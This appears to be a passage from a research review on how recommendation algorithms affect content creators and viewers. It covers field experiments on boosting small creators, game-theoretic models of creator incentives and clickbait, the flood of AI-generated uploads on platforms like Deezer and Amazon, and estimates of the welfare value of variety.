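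Product managers at the platform told the researchers that small creators make more unusual videos, which heavy viewers may value more. Consistent with this, active viewers watched videos from slightly fewer categories when the platform removed some of the small creators' videos. Hu and colleagues also used the HHI to measure how concentrated each creator's videos were by topic. The average was lower for small creators (0.10) than for others (0.15), which would mean small creators' videos were more varied. This comparison is hard to interpret because a creator who posts one video has an HHI of 1, and an average of 0.10 would require the typical small creator to cover at least ten topics in a week. The figures may therefore include people who posted nothing.

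An 11-day test is also too short to measure the main long-term benefit of showing small creators, which is that a few of them will become popular. The platform loses some watch time when it tries them out, and any benefit comes later.

### Boosting small creators

The second experiment ran earlier in the same year, from 18 March to 1 April. The platform raised the ranking weight of videos by about 480,000 small creators and compared them with the same number whose videos it ranked as usual. The boosted group received 265.65 percent more exposure than the comparison group.

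Boosted creators uploaded 5.87 percent more videos. Those who posted did so on 2.89 percent more days, and they replied more often to comments on their videos. Likes and comments per view did not change noticeably, so Hu and colleagues conclude that creators made more videos without lowering quality. That conclusion covers only the 19 percent of creators who uploaded something during the two weeks, and the boost may have changed which creators uploaded.

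A large increase in exposure therefore produced a small increase in work. Most of these people were probably posting for fun and had jobs, school or families to attend to. The boost also gave them little financial reason to post more. Hu and colleagues didn't measure income, but nobody with fewer than 1,000 followers would qualify for advertising revenue on YouTube or TikTok.

The effect on followers was much larger, with boosted creators gaining 289.81 percent more new followers than the comparison group, or about 3.9 times as many. Exposure rose by roughly the same proportion, which suggests that the additional viewers were about as likely to follow a creator as the usual ones. If the platform had already shown small creators to everyone who might like them, each additional view should have brought in fewer followers.

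The exact percentage is very uncertain, though, because it is calculated from the comparison group's average gain in followers, which was barely distinguishable from zero. A few breakout successes also dominate the data. One creator gained about a third as many followers as the entire comparison group. The direction of the effect is clear, but a repeat of the experiment could easily produce 150 or 500 percent.

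The benefits also went disproportionately to creators who were already doing well. Hu and colleagues looked separately at the creators whose videos had received the most views in the two weeks before the test. They made up 0.83 percent of the sample and had 79 percent of its views. The boost brought each of them about 80 times as many additional followers as it brought each of the others. By the published estimates, they received between 40 and 50 percent of all the additional followers. Their uploads also rose by about seven times as many videos per person. In percentage terms, uploads rose more among the less popular creators, by about 6 percent compared with 3 percent for the popular ones, because the less popular creators had posted so little before.

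Hu and colleagues suggest that better-known small creators are better at turning views into followers. These creators may also have received more of the extra views. A higher ranking weight can help a video only if the system was already considering it, which is more likely for creators whose videos people have watched recently. The results don't separate these two explanations.

In CUHK Business School's *Small video content creators may be mightier than they look*, Philip Zhang, one of the researchers, advises platforms to direct more views to relatively popular small creators. That is a reasonable way to find future stars, but as a way to help small creators in general, it would leave out more than 99 percent of them.

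### Hiding some of the stars

Zeng, Zhang and colleagues studied the opposite change in *The Impact of Recommender Systems on Content Consumption and Production*. From 8 to 15 January 2021, a large video platform, which they call Platform V, stopped recommending certain stars to 10 percent of its users. Stars were the top 0.3 percent of creators by followers, and the platform hid a random 15 percent of them, or fewer than one creator in 2,000. Another 10 percent of users served as the comparison group. Everyone's recommendations were still personalised, but the system filled the gaps with the next videos in line, usually from less popular creators.

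The researchers analysed a random sample of 100,000 people who had both watched and uploaded a video in the previous month. Such people supplied about 90 percent of the platform's videos and about 30 percent of its watch time. Some people in the sample could no longer see certain star creators. The typical creator recommended to them had 25.64 percent fewer followers, and they spent 1.34 percent less time watching and uploaded 2.71 percent more videos.

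The fall in watch time fits the experiment by Hu and colleagues. In both, viewers watched slightly more on average when the feed contained more from established creators. The increase in uploads is more surprising, because only what these users saw had changed and they had received no additional exposure.

Zeng and colleagues offer two explanations. One is that people who watch less have more time to make videos. The other is that people compare themselves with the creators they see, and are more willing to post when those creators are closer to their own level. The experiment changed both things together, so its results can't separate them. The second explanation would matter more for small creators, because a feed full of stars would then discourage people from posting even if it didn't change how many views they get.

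The extra videos were no more popular than usual. Over the following two years, Zeng and colleagues found no significant difference between the two groups in likes, comments or shares per video. The users who uploaded more also didn't gain more followers by the end of the test.

To judge whether this trade-off is worthwhile, the researchers built a model in which each user divides limited time between watching videos, making them and doing other things. Users get more out of watching when the recommended creators are more popular, but a wider popularity gap between those creators and the user makes creating videos less attractive. The researchers estimated the model from the experiment's data and used it to find the best level of creator popularity for the platform to recommend.

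At the starting point, half of the videos that people watched came from creators at least as popular as the makers of the top 1 percent of uploads. In the model, this level of skew, the 99th percentile, is the best choice for a platform that values only watch time. When the platform also values uploads, the best choice falls to the 94th percentile, and the combined value of viewing and uploads rises by 5 percent.

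The model divided users into four groups. The best level was the 71st percentile for the group whose willingness to upload depended most on whom they saw, which was about a third of users, and the 98th or 99th for the other three groups. A platform could therefore recommend less popular creators to that one group while changing little for the rest, and this raised the combined value by 7 percent instead of 5.

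These gains depend on how much an additional upload is worth compared with an additional hour of viewing. Platform V supplied that number, and the researchers can't publish it. The experiment found that the additional uploads attract no more interest than others, so their value is questionable on a platform that already receives an enormous number. The sample leaves out most users, who watch but never post, and Zeng and colleagues acknowledge that popular videos would probably serve these people better. Their model also treats each creator's popularity as fixed, although a lasting change in recommendations would eventually change which creators are popular.

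### Whose views were they?

In a feed, an extra view for one creator is usually a view lost by another. Any experiment that boosts some creators and compares them with others therefore has a problem with interference, because the comparison group loses some of the views that the boosted group gains.

Suppose 1,000 small creators share 100,000 views, or 100 each. The platform then makes some of them twice as likely as the rest to appear in feeds, while total views stay the same.

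| Creators boosted | Views for each boosted creator | Views for each other creator | Gain measured by the test |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 100 | – |
| 10 | 198 | 99 | 100% |
| 500 | 133 | 67 | 100% |
| All 1,000 | 100 | – | No comparison group left |

According to the test, the boost doubles a creator's views whether it covers 10 creators or 500. With 10, this is nearly correct, since their views rise from 100 to 198. With 500, the boosted creators' views rise by only a third, and the rest of the measured difference comes from views the other creators lost. If the platform boosts everyone because of this result, nobody gains any views.

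The example is extreme because small creators compete only with each other. On a real platform, some of the additional views would come from stars. Suppose stars receive another 900,000 views. Giving all 1,000 small creators 265 percent more exposure would take 265,000 views from stars, or 29 percent of their total. Small creators as a group would gain, but viewers might not accept such a large change. Platform V's users watched 1.34 percent less when it hid fewer than one creator in 2,000, so total views would probably fall.

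The boost that Hu and colleagues studied is closest to the second row of the table. The experiment covered less than 1 percent of the platform's traffic, so the comparison group can't have lost much, and the researchers didn't adjust for interference. Their results are therefore a fair measure of what happens to a small creator who gets a boost when most others don't. They are a much weaker guide to what would happen if the platform boosted every small creator. The gains in views and followers would certainly be smaller, and the increase in uploads probably would be too, since it was a response to those views. Hu and colleagues recommend that future tests randomise both creators and viewers.

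### What a cleaner test costs

A test of that kind splits the platform into miniature versions of itself. The platform assigns, say, 10 percent of creators and 10 percent of viewers to one version and the same shares to another, and shows viewers only videos by creators in their own version. It can then boost every small creator in the first version and none in the second, so boosted creators cannot take views from the comparison group. In the example above, where small creators compete only for a fixed number of views, the test would correctly show no gain.

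*The Price of Isolation* (Shen, Li and colleagues, August 2026) showed that splitting a platform has side effects of its own. The researchers, who work at Snap, the company behind Snapchat, gave every group the same ranking rules, so any difference between groups came from the split itself. They restricted only new or little-known posts. They compared 10 percent of viewers, who could see such posts from 70 percent of creators, with another 10 percent, who could see them from only 10 percent of creators.

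With the smaller selection, viewers spent 12.3 percent less time on these posts and watched 19.0 percent fewer of them to the end. In an even smaller version, with 2 percent of viewers and 2 percent of creators, viewing time was 29.8 percent lower. Viewers made up part of the difference by watching slightly more from established creators, and the effect on the whole feed was about a tenth as large. But a test of whether a boost helps newcomers has to measure the kind of post that is most affected.

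The size of the effect is surprising for a platform with so many posts. One might expect a tenth of a huge catalogue to contain something almost as good for each viewer as the whole. That depends on how much better the best match is than the next best. Suppose the appeal of each post to a viewer is a random number between 0 and 1. The best of 7,000 posts will score about 0.9999 on average and the best of 1,000 about 0.999, so the viewer loses less than 0.1 percent. If a few posts are exceptionally good matches and there is no such ceiling, the loss follows a different rule:

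loss = 1 − p^(1/b)

Here p is the share of posts that remain and b measures how quickly exceptional matches become rare. The size of the catalogue doesn't appear in the formula, so the platform's growth doesn't reduce the loss. Snap's data on viewing time imply that b is about 14.9. Cutting the catalogue from 70 to 10 percent of creators leaves a seventh of the posts, which gives a loss of about 12 percent.

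Shen and colleagues checked the formula in a separate experiment that hid a random 10 percent of all posts from each viewer. The formula predicted a 0.7 percent fall in viewing time, and the observed fall was 1.2 percent, with a margin of error of 0.7 points. For the smallest version of the platform, the formula predicted a 21 percent loss, but the observed loss was 30 percent. The formula seems reliable for moderate restrictions but seems to underestimate the losses from severe ones. Unlike the experiment in which Hu and colleagues found a gain in watch time, the random removal hid popular posts as well as obscure ones.

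Such tests are still useful despite their side effects, because both halves lose about the same amount and most of the loss cancels out when researchers compare them. But the test measures a boost on a platform with poorer recommendations than the real one, and it has fewer viewers, which makes small differences harder to detect. To keep the loss in viewing time below 5 percent, each half would need 47 percent of all creators and viewers, leaving almost no room for other experiments. No split would be large enough to do the same for completed views. When a split is impractical, Shen and colleagues suggest alternatives such as switching the whole platform back and forth between the old and new rules. As a last resort, a platform can run an ordinary test on creators alone and rely on it only for the direction of the effect.

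Creators in Snap's test posted less when their exposure fell. Those in the 10 percent version received 32.1 percent less viewing time on their new posts than similar creators whose posts could reach 70 percent of viewers, and they submitted 2.4 percent fewer posts. In the 2 percent version, viewing time fell by 46.3 percent and submissions by 3.6 percent. Together with the boost that Hu and colleagues studied, these results suggest that doubling a creator's views raises uploads by about 3 or 4 percent, and that halving them reduces uploads by a similar amount. The two experiments are only roughly comparable, because Snap counted viewing of new posts alone and the two companies' creators may differ. Both also measured posting over a limited period, so they don't show whether creators eventually gave up.

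## How do creators change what they make in response to ranking?

In the previous section's experiments, large changes in exposure changed uploads by only a few percent. But those experiments lasted for a limited time, and over longer periods creators can also switch topics, put in more or less effort, copy whatever is doing well, or quit. A ranking system that suits today's videos could therefore lead to a better or worse selection next year.

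Musicians have changed the length and structure of their songs to suit Spotify's algorithm and payment rules, according to Jagadeesan, Garg and Steinhardt (2022) in *Supply-Side Equilibria in Recommender Systems*. In 2018, BuzzFeed's chief executive, Jonah Peretti, warned that an update to Facebook's main feed was boosting junk and divisive content, as Hron, Krauth and colleagues (2022) recount in *Modeling Content Creator Incentives on Algorithm-Curated Platforms*.

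Platforms find it hard to measure how creators respond to ranking, because a clean test has to split the platform, as Snap's did, and because creators take time to adapt, as Hron and colleagues point out. Researchers have therefore relied mostly on models that treat creators as players in a game. These researchers look for a Nash equilibrium, in which no creator could do better by changing only their own content.

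### Two creators and two audiences

Suppose a platform has 100 viewers. Sixty want football videos and 40 want gardening videos, and they skip anything else. Two creators each choose a subject, and the feed shows each viewer whichever video suits them better. If both creators choose football, they get 30 views each. Either could get 40 by making gardening videos instead, so one of them switches.

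If 70 viewers want football and 30 want gardening, two football creators get 35 views each, and either would get only 30 by switching to gardening. Both stay with football, and the viewers who want gardening get nothing they want. With two creators, the smaller group gets its own creator only if it is more than half the size of the larger one.

| Football fans | Gardening fans | Views each if both choose football | Views for one who switches to gardening | Result |
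|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | 40 | 30 | 40 | One creator serves each group |
| 70 | 30 | 35 | 30 | Both serve the larger group |

The 70–30 result changes if a third creator arrives. A third football creator would get about 23 views, so the newcomer chooses gardening and gets 30. The result also changes if advertisers pay 20% more per view to reach gardeners, because 30 gardening views are then worth as much as 36 football views.

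Creators also have less reason to serve an audience that will watch whatever the feed offers. If the 40 gardeners in the first case would watch football when the feed offered nothing else, two football creators would get 50 views each and neither would switch to gardening.

The last condition is the accuracy of the feed. In the 60–40 case where viewers skip the wrong subject, the feed might pick one of the two videos at random for 60 percent of viewers. Each gardener would then have a 30 percent chance of seeing football instead. The gardening creator would get 28 views, fewer than the 30 available from football, so both creators would choose football.

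### Sameness and specialisation

Hron and colleagues generalise this last result. In their "exposure game", each viewer and each video is a list of numbers, as in Instagram's two-tower model, and the platform calculates a score for how well each video matches each viewer. The chance that the feed shows video i is

pᵢ = exp(scoreᵢ / τ) / Σ exp(scoreⱼ / τ)

where the sum covers all videos and τ (tau), the "temperature", sets how much randomness there is. Suppose two videos score 1 and 0.5 for the same viewer. At a temperature of 0.1, the better match appears 99 percent of the time, and at a temperature of 1 it appears 62 percent of the time. Creators can make any kind of video, and each tries to get as much exposure as possible.

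At high temperatures, creators all converge on the same video, aimed at the average viewer. Matching a few people's tastes closely then brings little extra exposure from them, so creators do best by appealing a little to everybody. At low temperatures, creators look for niches and defend them, although in some cases they never settle. Hron and colleagues also simulated 10 or 100 creators competing for audiences based on real data, using film ratings from 943 people and music data from 13,698. The creators converged at a temperature of 1 in both datasets.

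Hron and colleagues conclude that exploration may encourage uniform, broadly appealing content. This does not necessarily contradict the earlier case for exploration, because their recommender never learns from the videos it tries out, so the result is about permanent randomness. A short trial that helps the platform find a niche creator's audience could have the opposite effect by making the feed more accurate afterwards. The model's temperature, which sets how random recommendations are, also represents the extra views that high positions bring and unpredictable behaviour by viewers. The model also assumes that creators are equally skilled, know exactly what viewers like and compete for a fixed amount of attention.

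In the model by Jagadeesan and colleagues, the feed has no randomness and creators choose quality as well as subject. Costs rise with quality raised to a power, β (beta). Suppose half the audience wants only comedy and the other half only drama, and a video that is good at one of them costs 1 unit. In the model, a video that is just as good at both has an overall quality of √2 (about 1.41), so it costs 1.41 to the power β.

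| β | Cost of one video that is good at both | Cost of two separate videos |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.41 | 2 |
| 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 4 | 4 | 2 |

When β is 2 or less, there is an equilibrium in which all creators make the same blend of comedy and drama. When it is higher, they specialise. The threshold rises if the two audiences' tastes overlap:

β* = 2 / (1 − overlap)

Here overlap ranges from 0, for audiences with nothing in common, to 1, for identical audiences. With an overlap of 0.5, creators make the same kind of video unless β is above 4. This formula applies to audiences of equal size.

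The number of creators doesn't affect the threshold, although adding a third creator changed the result in the football example. Competition can also change how much creators in this model spend on quality. With only one kind of viewer, for example, more rivals mean a smaller chance of winning each view, so creators spend less.

Specialisation can also let creators earn a profit, because each faces less direct competition. If they all make the same kind of video, competition reduces their expected profit to zero. A niche can therefore be worth more to a creator than its size suggests, as long as the feed can reach its audience.

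Both models suggest that accurate feeds encourage variety. Aridor and colleagues similarly suggest, based on the Netflix experiment, that better algorithms make middle-tail titles more worthwhile to produce, but they measured viewing rather than production decisions.

### Clickbait and quality

Creators can also attract attention with tricks such as misleading headlines. *Clickbait vs. Quality* (Immorlica, Jagadeesan and Lucier, 2024) models creators who choose both how good their content is and how many tricks to use. Quality and tricks both raise engagement, the recorded use that platforms optimise, but tricks are cheaper. Viewers enjoy quality, dislike tricks and do not watch anything that leaves them worse off than not watching.

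To see how this works, suppose that tricks cost nothing and that

engagement = quality + tricks

enjoyment = 1 + quality − tricks

An honest video with a quality of 3 scores 3 for engagement and gives viewers 4 points of enjoyment. A rival video with a quality of 2 and 3 points of tricks scores 5, so it ranks first, but viewers get no enjoyment from it. The honest creator can take first place by adding 4 points of tricks, which raises the video's score to 7 but reduces viewers' enjoyment to zero.

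In this example, the better video ends up with more tricks, because viewers will put up with more of them in a good video before they leave. Immorlica and colleagues prove that the same pattern holds in their model and also find it in a set of Twitter posts. The Twitter correlation fits the model, but it could also arise because skilled writers are good at both quality and tricks.

Viewers could even be better off with random recommendations. In the example, creators would then have no reason to put effort into quality or use tricks, and each viewer would get 1 point from an effortless video instead of 0. The researchers also show that ranking by engagement can produce less engagement than ranking by quality, once creators adjust. Making tricks harder to use can also lower the average quality of what people watch, because creators improve quality partly to make up for their tricks.

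The model assumes that viewers can judge a video before they watch it, which leaves out the deception in real clickbait. If platforms count a view when someone clicks on a misleading title, clickbait can succeed without quality, at least until viewers learn to avoid it. Ranking by quality is also only a theoretical benchmark, because platforms can't observe quality directly.

Qian and Jain (2024) find in *Digital Content Creation* that a platform sharing advertising revenue with creators can gain by sometimes recommending a video that isn't a viewer's ideal match, to reward creators for better work.

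Suppose two creators each have 50 viewers who prefer their subject. Each view earns 1 unit, and making a better video costs 15. If the feed considers only the subject, a better video raises a creator's views by a fifth, from 50 to 60. The extra 10 units don't cover the cost, so neither creator improves. Now suppose the feed also sends 10 of the other creator's viewers to whoever has the better video. A creator who improves alone gets 72 views, or 57 units after costs, which is more than 50. Both therefore improve, and each gets 60 views from their original audience.

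Viewers now have better videos on the subjects they like, and the platform has 120 views to sell instead of 100. But each creator is left with 45 after costs, down from 50. Creators would gain only if the platform passed on some of its additional revenue. Qian and Jain show that platforms, viewers and creators can all benefit, but the example suggests that creators' gains depend on how the platform pays them.

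### Is it worth starting?

These models mostly take the number of creators as given. In *Entry Barriers in Content Markets*, Zhu, Xie and Cheung (2025) ask whether another creator would want to join. They assume a limited budget, and their first payment rule pays creators according to their quality rank.

Suppose three creators compete for $1,000, which the top two split equally, and costs rise in proportion to quality. In equilibrium, each creator varies how much they spend, between nothing and $500. One who spends $250 finishes in the top two half the time, so the expected prize is $250 and the expected profit is zero. If a fourth creator with the same costs joins and the other three carry on as before, a newcomer who spends $250 finishes in the top two only about 21 percent of the time, so the expected prize is $104. Zhu and colleagues prove that, under fairly general conditions, a newcomer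 can't expect a profit at any level of quality.

Under certain assumptions about creators' costs, a platform gets the best single item by paying its whole pool of money to the top-ranked creator, and the highest average quality by splitting the pool equally among all but the lowest-ranked creator. A platform that cares most about hits may therefore have reason to pay very unequally.

The second payment rule gives each creator a share of the pot equal to their share of total quality, much as Spotify's royalty pools divide money by streams. Whether someone joins then depends only on how much it costs them to make low-quality content. If the pot is $1,000 and existing creators' quality adds up to 50 units, a newcomer's first unit earns about $20. Anyone who can make that unit for less will join, however much excellent content would cost them. A technology that makes mediocre content almost free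 would therefore bring in many new creators.

Nguyen (2025), in *Incentivizing High Quality Entrants When Creators Are Strategic*, models newcomers who decide how much work to put in before the platform knows anything about them. Those who expect few views have little reason to try hard. In the model, the platform guarantees some early views, sets a pass mark and gives much more exposure to creators who reach it.

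The pass mark determines how much creators gain from extra effort. Suppose a newcomer is guaranteed 20 views and, by working harder, could raise the chance of a like on each view from 10 to 15 percent.

| Likes needed from 20 views | Chance of passing without extra work | Chance of passing with extra work | Gain in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 88% | 96% | 8 |
| 3 | 32% | 60% | 27 |
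| 8 | 0.04% | 0.6% | 0.6 |

Newcomers have little reason to improve if almost everyone or almost nobody reaches the pass mark. Nguyen recommends setting it between these extremes, giving the guaranteed views as early as possible and making a one-time payment for passing. This form of exploration rewards good work because it is a test with consequences, unlike the permanent randomness in the exposure game.

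### When some viewers pay for others

Exposure rewards creators because they can turn it into sponsorships and other income outside the platform. Chen, Li and Preuss (2026), in *Algorithmic Attention and Content Creation on Social Media Platforms*, cite a forecast that sponsored content will make up 59 percent of American social media creators' revenue in 2026, compared with 24.4 percent for platforms' payments. They ask how a platform funded by advertising should distribute exposure.

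In one model, a creator with a larger audience works harder, which makes the videos better for everyone who watches. Viewers enjoy videos in one favourite category, and every minute they spend on videos or adverts counts against that enjoyment. The platform earns money by showing adverts, which viewers accept only if they enjoy the rest of the feed enough.

A platform may show a popular creator's videos to people who aren't interested in them, because the bigger audience encourages the creator to make better videos. Chen and colleagues call this an attention subsidy. Suppose a football creator has 1,000 fans, and the platform also shows the videos to 100 people who don't care about football. Each of those 100 people loses 2 points of enjoyment, or 200 in all. If the videos improve enough to give each fan an extra half a point, the fans gain 500 in all, and the platform can show them more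 adverts. With only 300 fans, the gain would be 150 points, less than the 200 lost, so the platform wouldn't do it.

The platform's best policy creates an "attention cliff", where creators below a certain level of ability get no exposure and those just above it get a substantial amount. Moderately able creators get additional exposure within their own category, and the most able may also be shown to people with other interests. Small categories have fewer fans to benefit, so only very able creators are worth including. The threshold rises further because the platform doesn't know how much each viewer values good videos, and this can eliminate an entire category.

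A platform that behaved like this would look biased towards popular creators, because it would recommend them to people who would prefer something else, even if it knew everyone's tastes perfectly. The researchers also find that when adverts become more profitable, platforms switch from rewarding the most able creators with exposure to paying them cash, which makes recommendations more relevant.

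The argument depends on how strongly creators respond to attention. Small creators uploaded only slightly more when the Asian video platform boosted them. But Chen and colleagues describe creators who can profit from a large audience, and the boosting experiment provides little evidence about how much more effort an established creator would make. They also cite a study of Reddit in which anonymous users' posting responded strongly to attention, even though it brought them little money or reputation.

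### What creators have done in practice

There is little field evidence on what makes creators' work more alike or more varied, and some of the best comes from a shock to competition rather than a change in ranking. In *Does Generative AI Crowd Out Human Creators?*, Kim, Jin and Lee (2026) studied Pixiv, a platform for anime- and manga-style art, before and after the launch of a prominent AI image generator. They followed existing artists who didn't adopt AI as their main tool.

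Illustrators uploaded significantly fewer pictures after the launch, and their work received fewer bookmarks. The fall was larger among those who drew characters from franchises, such as Pokémon, that attracted more AI images. Comic artists cut back less, probably because a comic needs a consistent style across pictures, which was harder for AI to produce. Illustrators more exposed to AI competition also avoided tags common on AI images and drew characters from a wider range of franchises.

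This fits the football example, in which crowding pushes creators towards less popular subjects. But the artists also spread their risk by each covering more subjects instead of specialising in one. The study's main findings don't show whether the platform as a whole became more varied, and they don't separate the effect of Pixiv's ranking from viewers' own choices.

Evidence on whether creators quit is also limited, because the exposure experiments were too short to show it. The YouTube creators who turned to members-only posts on Patreon kept up their free posts, so creators may stay on a platform that pays badly because it still helps them find an audience. If some do leave, their viewers lose work they liked, and a short experiment wouldn't detect that loss.

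To test the models properly, a platform would have to run a split like Snap's, with different ranking rules in each part, long enough for creators to change what they make.

### More uploads for the same attention

Generative AI makes content much cheaper to produce, but it doesn't give viewers more time. Chen and colleagues estimate that TikTok users upload about 34 million videos a day. Giving each video 100 trial views would take 3.4 billion views a day, and twice that if uploads doubled. To keep the total at 3.4 billion, the platform would then have to test only half of the videos or give each one 50 views.

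Shorter trials also give newcomers fewer views and less reason to try hard, even if most of the additional uploads are poor. In the example based on Nguyen's model, extra work raises a newcomer's chance of passing by up to 27 percentage points with 20 guaranteed views. With 10 views, the most effective pass mark is two likes, and the same work raises the chance by 19 points.

Creators lose much less if the platform can identify poor or unwanted uploads without showing them to anyone, as the French music service Deezer is trying to do. AI-generated tracks passed half of Deezer's daily uploads in July 2026, according to Europa Press' *La música generada con IA supera ya el 50%* (2026), and Deezer's chief executive put the number at about 90,000 a day, according to RTL's *90.000 chansons générées par IA chaque jour* (2026). If Deezer gave every new track an equal share of a fixed number of trial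 plays, human artists would get less than half the plays they would get without AI uploads.

Deezer instead excludes tracks that it identifies as fully AI-generated from its recommendations. *AI music toggle lets users filter content* (Wendel, 2026) reports that it had excluded more than 42 million by October and planned to let users hide AI music from their searches before the end of the year. Deezer says it filters out 99.9 percent of AI music, according to RTL. At 90,000 tracks a day, about 90 would get through. Mistakes in the other direction matter more to newcomers, because a human artist wrongly identified as AI would lose all recommendations.

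Belfiore (2026) reports in *Deezer : plus de la moitié des titres soumis chaque jour sont générés* that the surge in AI-generated uploads has had little effect on listening. This doesn't show that listeners would reject AI music if Deezer recommended it, since tracks without recommendations are hard to find. Deezer's data show that 57 percent of people have fully AI-generated music in their playlists, although 74 percent of streaming users in a survey didn't think they had any (Wendel, 2026, *Deezer-Ipsos Survey*). The 57 percent figure is compatible with little total listening, because a person with one AI track among hundreds is counted.

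Books offer better evidence on how AI affects demand for human work. Reimers and Waldfogel (2026), in *AI and the Quantity and Quality of Creative Products*, found that new ebooks on Amazon rose from about 100,000 a month in 2022 to more than 300,000 in late 2025. They ran AI-detection software on samples from about 48,000 books. The share flagged as containing AI text was close to zero until 2022 and passed 60 percent during 2025.

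Most of the new books attracted few readers. After adjusting for category and publication date, Reimers and Waldfogel estimate that books with AI text receive about 61 percent fewer ratings, which they use as a measure of sales. The 200 most popular new books in each category each month were no more popular than before, but those further down the list were more popular, so the additional books strengthened the middle of the market.

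Much of this gap arises because authors who use AI tend to be newer and less successful. When Reimers and Waldfogel compared books by the same author, just over a third of the gap remained. Authors who had published before 2023 released more books than before, and the average human-written book received about as many ratings as in earlier years.

These results suggest that AI hasn't pushed out established authors, but they provide less evidence about human newcomers. The average across all human-written books could stay the same even if first-time authors lost readers. The reported figures don't show whether they did, which is the question that matters most for small creators.

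Reimers and Waldfogel also estimate that AI books raised the value readers get from new books by 0.4 percent in 2023, 3.3 percent in 2024 and 7.2 percent in 2025. Under other assumptions about how easily readers switch between books, the 2025 estimate ranges from 3.2 to 9.8 percent. In a newer version, *AI and the Quantity and Usage of Creative Products*, they describe the gain only as modest. The calculation compares all new books with only the human-written ones and leaves out the effort of searching through a longer list. The estimates are a poor guide to video feeds, where each added item takes a place another could have had.

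A less reassuring study of genre fiction, described in Krass's *AI-Assisted Writing*, found that AI-assisted books were flooding the market and diluting sales. Ratings are an imperfect substitute for sales, and an average across 30 categories could hide losses in a few of them. On Pixiv, where AI images compete directly with illustrators' work, established artists lost attention.

Some cheap uploads are copied from other creators rather than made with AI. In October 2026, YouTube changed its Shorts recommendations to favour original videos and reduce the reach of clips copied from other creators without adding anything, according to *YouTube updates Shorts algorithm to put more focus on original content* (Hutchinson, 2026). YouTube will probably show channels that mostly re-upload other people's work less often. In Zhu and colleagues' model, this would make it less profitable to enter with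 content that costs almost nothing to make.

The rule is about copying, so it doesn't by itself stop a new AI-generated video from counting as original. Small creators whose videos other channels copy should benefit, since they will compete less with copies of their own work. The rest of the views that copied videos lose could go to any original Short, including those by stars.

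## Are audiences better or worse off in the long run?

Reimers and Waldfogel's estimate for AI-assisted books put a value on variety. Economists usually measure this value as consumer surplus, which is the most that people would pay for something minus what they actually pay. Someone who would pay $3 for a song and buys it for $1 gains $2. A new song adds to consumer surplus only if it suits somebody better than what they could already get, so the benefit of more variety depends on how easily one item can replace another.

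### What a wider choice is worth

Aguiar and Waldfogel (2018), in *Quality Predictability and the Welfare Benefits from New Products*, estimated consumer surplus from song downloads. They used 2011 sales in 17 countries and a common type of demand model, in which each consumer either picks one song or buys nothing:

surplus = (M / α) × ln(1 + D^(1 − σ))

M is the number of purchases people could make, α (alpha) here converts satisfaction into money, and D combines the appeal of every song on sale. The value of variety depends mostly on σ (sigma), which runs from 0 to 1 and is higher when songs are closer substitutes.

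If every song is exactly as appealing, on average, as buying nothing, D is the number of songs. When that number rises from 100 to 300, the logarithm rises by 1.09 if σ is 0, but by only 0.21 if σ is 0.751, the value Aguiar and Waldfogel used for their main results. When σ is close to 1, additional songs barely increase the logarithm.

The researchers inferred each song's appeal from its sales, so a song that few people came across counts as unappealing even if many would have liked it. They had no prices for individual songs, so they calculated the dollar values by assuming that sellers charged whatever brought in the most revenue. If Apple kept songs cheap to sell devices, as the researchers think likely, the true benefits are larger.

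### Why watch time isn't welfare

A free video feed has no price, so platforms and most researchers use engagement to measure its value to viewers. Welfare is what people gain, judged by their own preferences, minus what they give up, and an extra hour of viewing may replace sleep or something they would have enjoyed more. On the platform that Luo and colleagues studied, clips telling people to go to bed increased late-night use, which would count as a success if judged by engagement.

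De Pasquale, Dean and Frasca (2026) note in *Recommender Systems as Control Systems* that people sometimes engage with content they find offensive or enraging. In a model by Immorlica and colleagues, clickbait tricks raise engagement even when viewers get no enjoyment from the content.

The error can also go the other way. If a better feed helps someone find what they want in ten minutes instead of twenty, their welfare rises and their watch time falls. The slightly higher viewing on Netflix after its updates, and the slightly lower viewing on platforms that favoured small creators, are therefore weak evidence of how much better or worse off viewers were.

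### The case that skew costs little

Many people like hits. In the MusicLab experiment, most of the songs that did well also appealed to visitors who saw no download counts. Hits also save people the effort of searching. In the simulation by Calvano and colleagues, consumers were slightly better off with the recommender even though it concentrated demand.

Judging by music sales, listeners would probably lose little if the most obscure songs disappeared. Americans could buy about 2.2 million songs in 2011, and those outside the top 100,000 made up less than 5 percent of sales. Aguiar and Waldfogel estimate that losing every song outside the top 100,000 would have cost consumers $86.4 million, or about 1.2 percent of what Americans spent on recorded music that year. Obscure songs are close substitutes for other songs, so most people would have found something else.

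Obscure titles may matter more for books than for music. Aguiar and Waldfogel cite an estimate by Brynjolfsson, Hu and Smith that access to titles outside the top 100,000 was worth about $1 billion to American readers in 2000, when those titles made up about 40 percent of sales. The 1.2 percent loss is also an average. A listener whose favourite genre consisted mostly of obscure songs would lose far more, while most people would hardly notice.

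### Nobody knows which song will be a hit

The $86.4 million estimate removes songs that turned out to be unpopular, but record companies don't know which songs those will be when they decide what to release. Aguiar and Waldfogel quote the screenwriter William Goldman, who wrote of the film business that "nobody knows anything", and cite industry reports that only about a tenth of new films succeed commercially.

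Suppose a company has nine songs with qualities from 1 to 9, can afford to release three, and has listeners who play only the best song available. If it can judge quality perfectly, it releases the songs rated 7, 8 and 9, and releasing the other six would add nothing. If it has to choose blindly, the best of its three songs has an average quality of 7.5. Releasing all nine raises that to 9.

In Aguiar and Waldfogel's model, a company estimates a song's revenue with some error and releases the song if the estimate exceeds the cost. Digital technology cut these costs, and the number of new releases tripled between 2000 and 2008. To value this increase, Aguiar and Waldfogel calculated how much worse off American consumers would have been without two-thirds of the songs released in 2011, about 90,000.

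The answer depends on which songs researchers remove when they estimate the effect. The usual long-tail calculation removes the songs that sold worst, as if companies could have predicted sales perfectly. Aguiar and Waldfogel instead removed the songs that looked least promising in advance, based on factors such as the artist's past sales, the genre and the record label. Their forecasts explained only about a third of the variation in songs' appeal, so some of the songs they removed had sold well.

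| How well companies can predict appeal | Gain in consumer surplus from tripling new songs | Gain in total welfare |
|---|---|---|
| Perfectly (the usual long-tail calculation) | $0.51 million | $6.20 million |
| About a third of the variation | $10.09 million | $71.72 million |
| Ratio | 19.8 | 11.6 |

Total welfare also includes the companies' revenue, minus the cost of releasing the songs. The researchers inferred that cost from the expected first-year revenue of the least promising song released, and estimated that it fell from about $1,800 to $19 per song.

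The ratio of about 20 hardly changes with σ, but it depends heavily on how well companies can predict which songs will succeed. If they could explain about 43 percent of the variation instead of 32 percent, the ratio would fall to about 7.6. Companies probably do predict better than the researchers could, since they have heard the songs. Even so, the benefit of trying many songs would be several times larger than the usual estimate.

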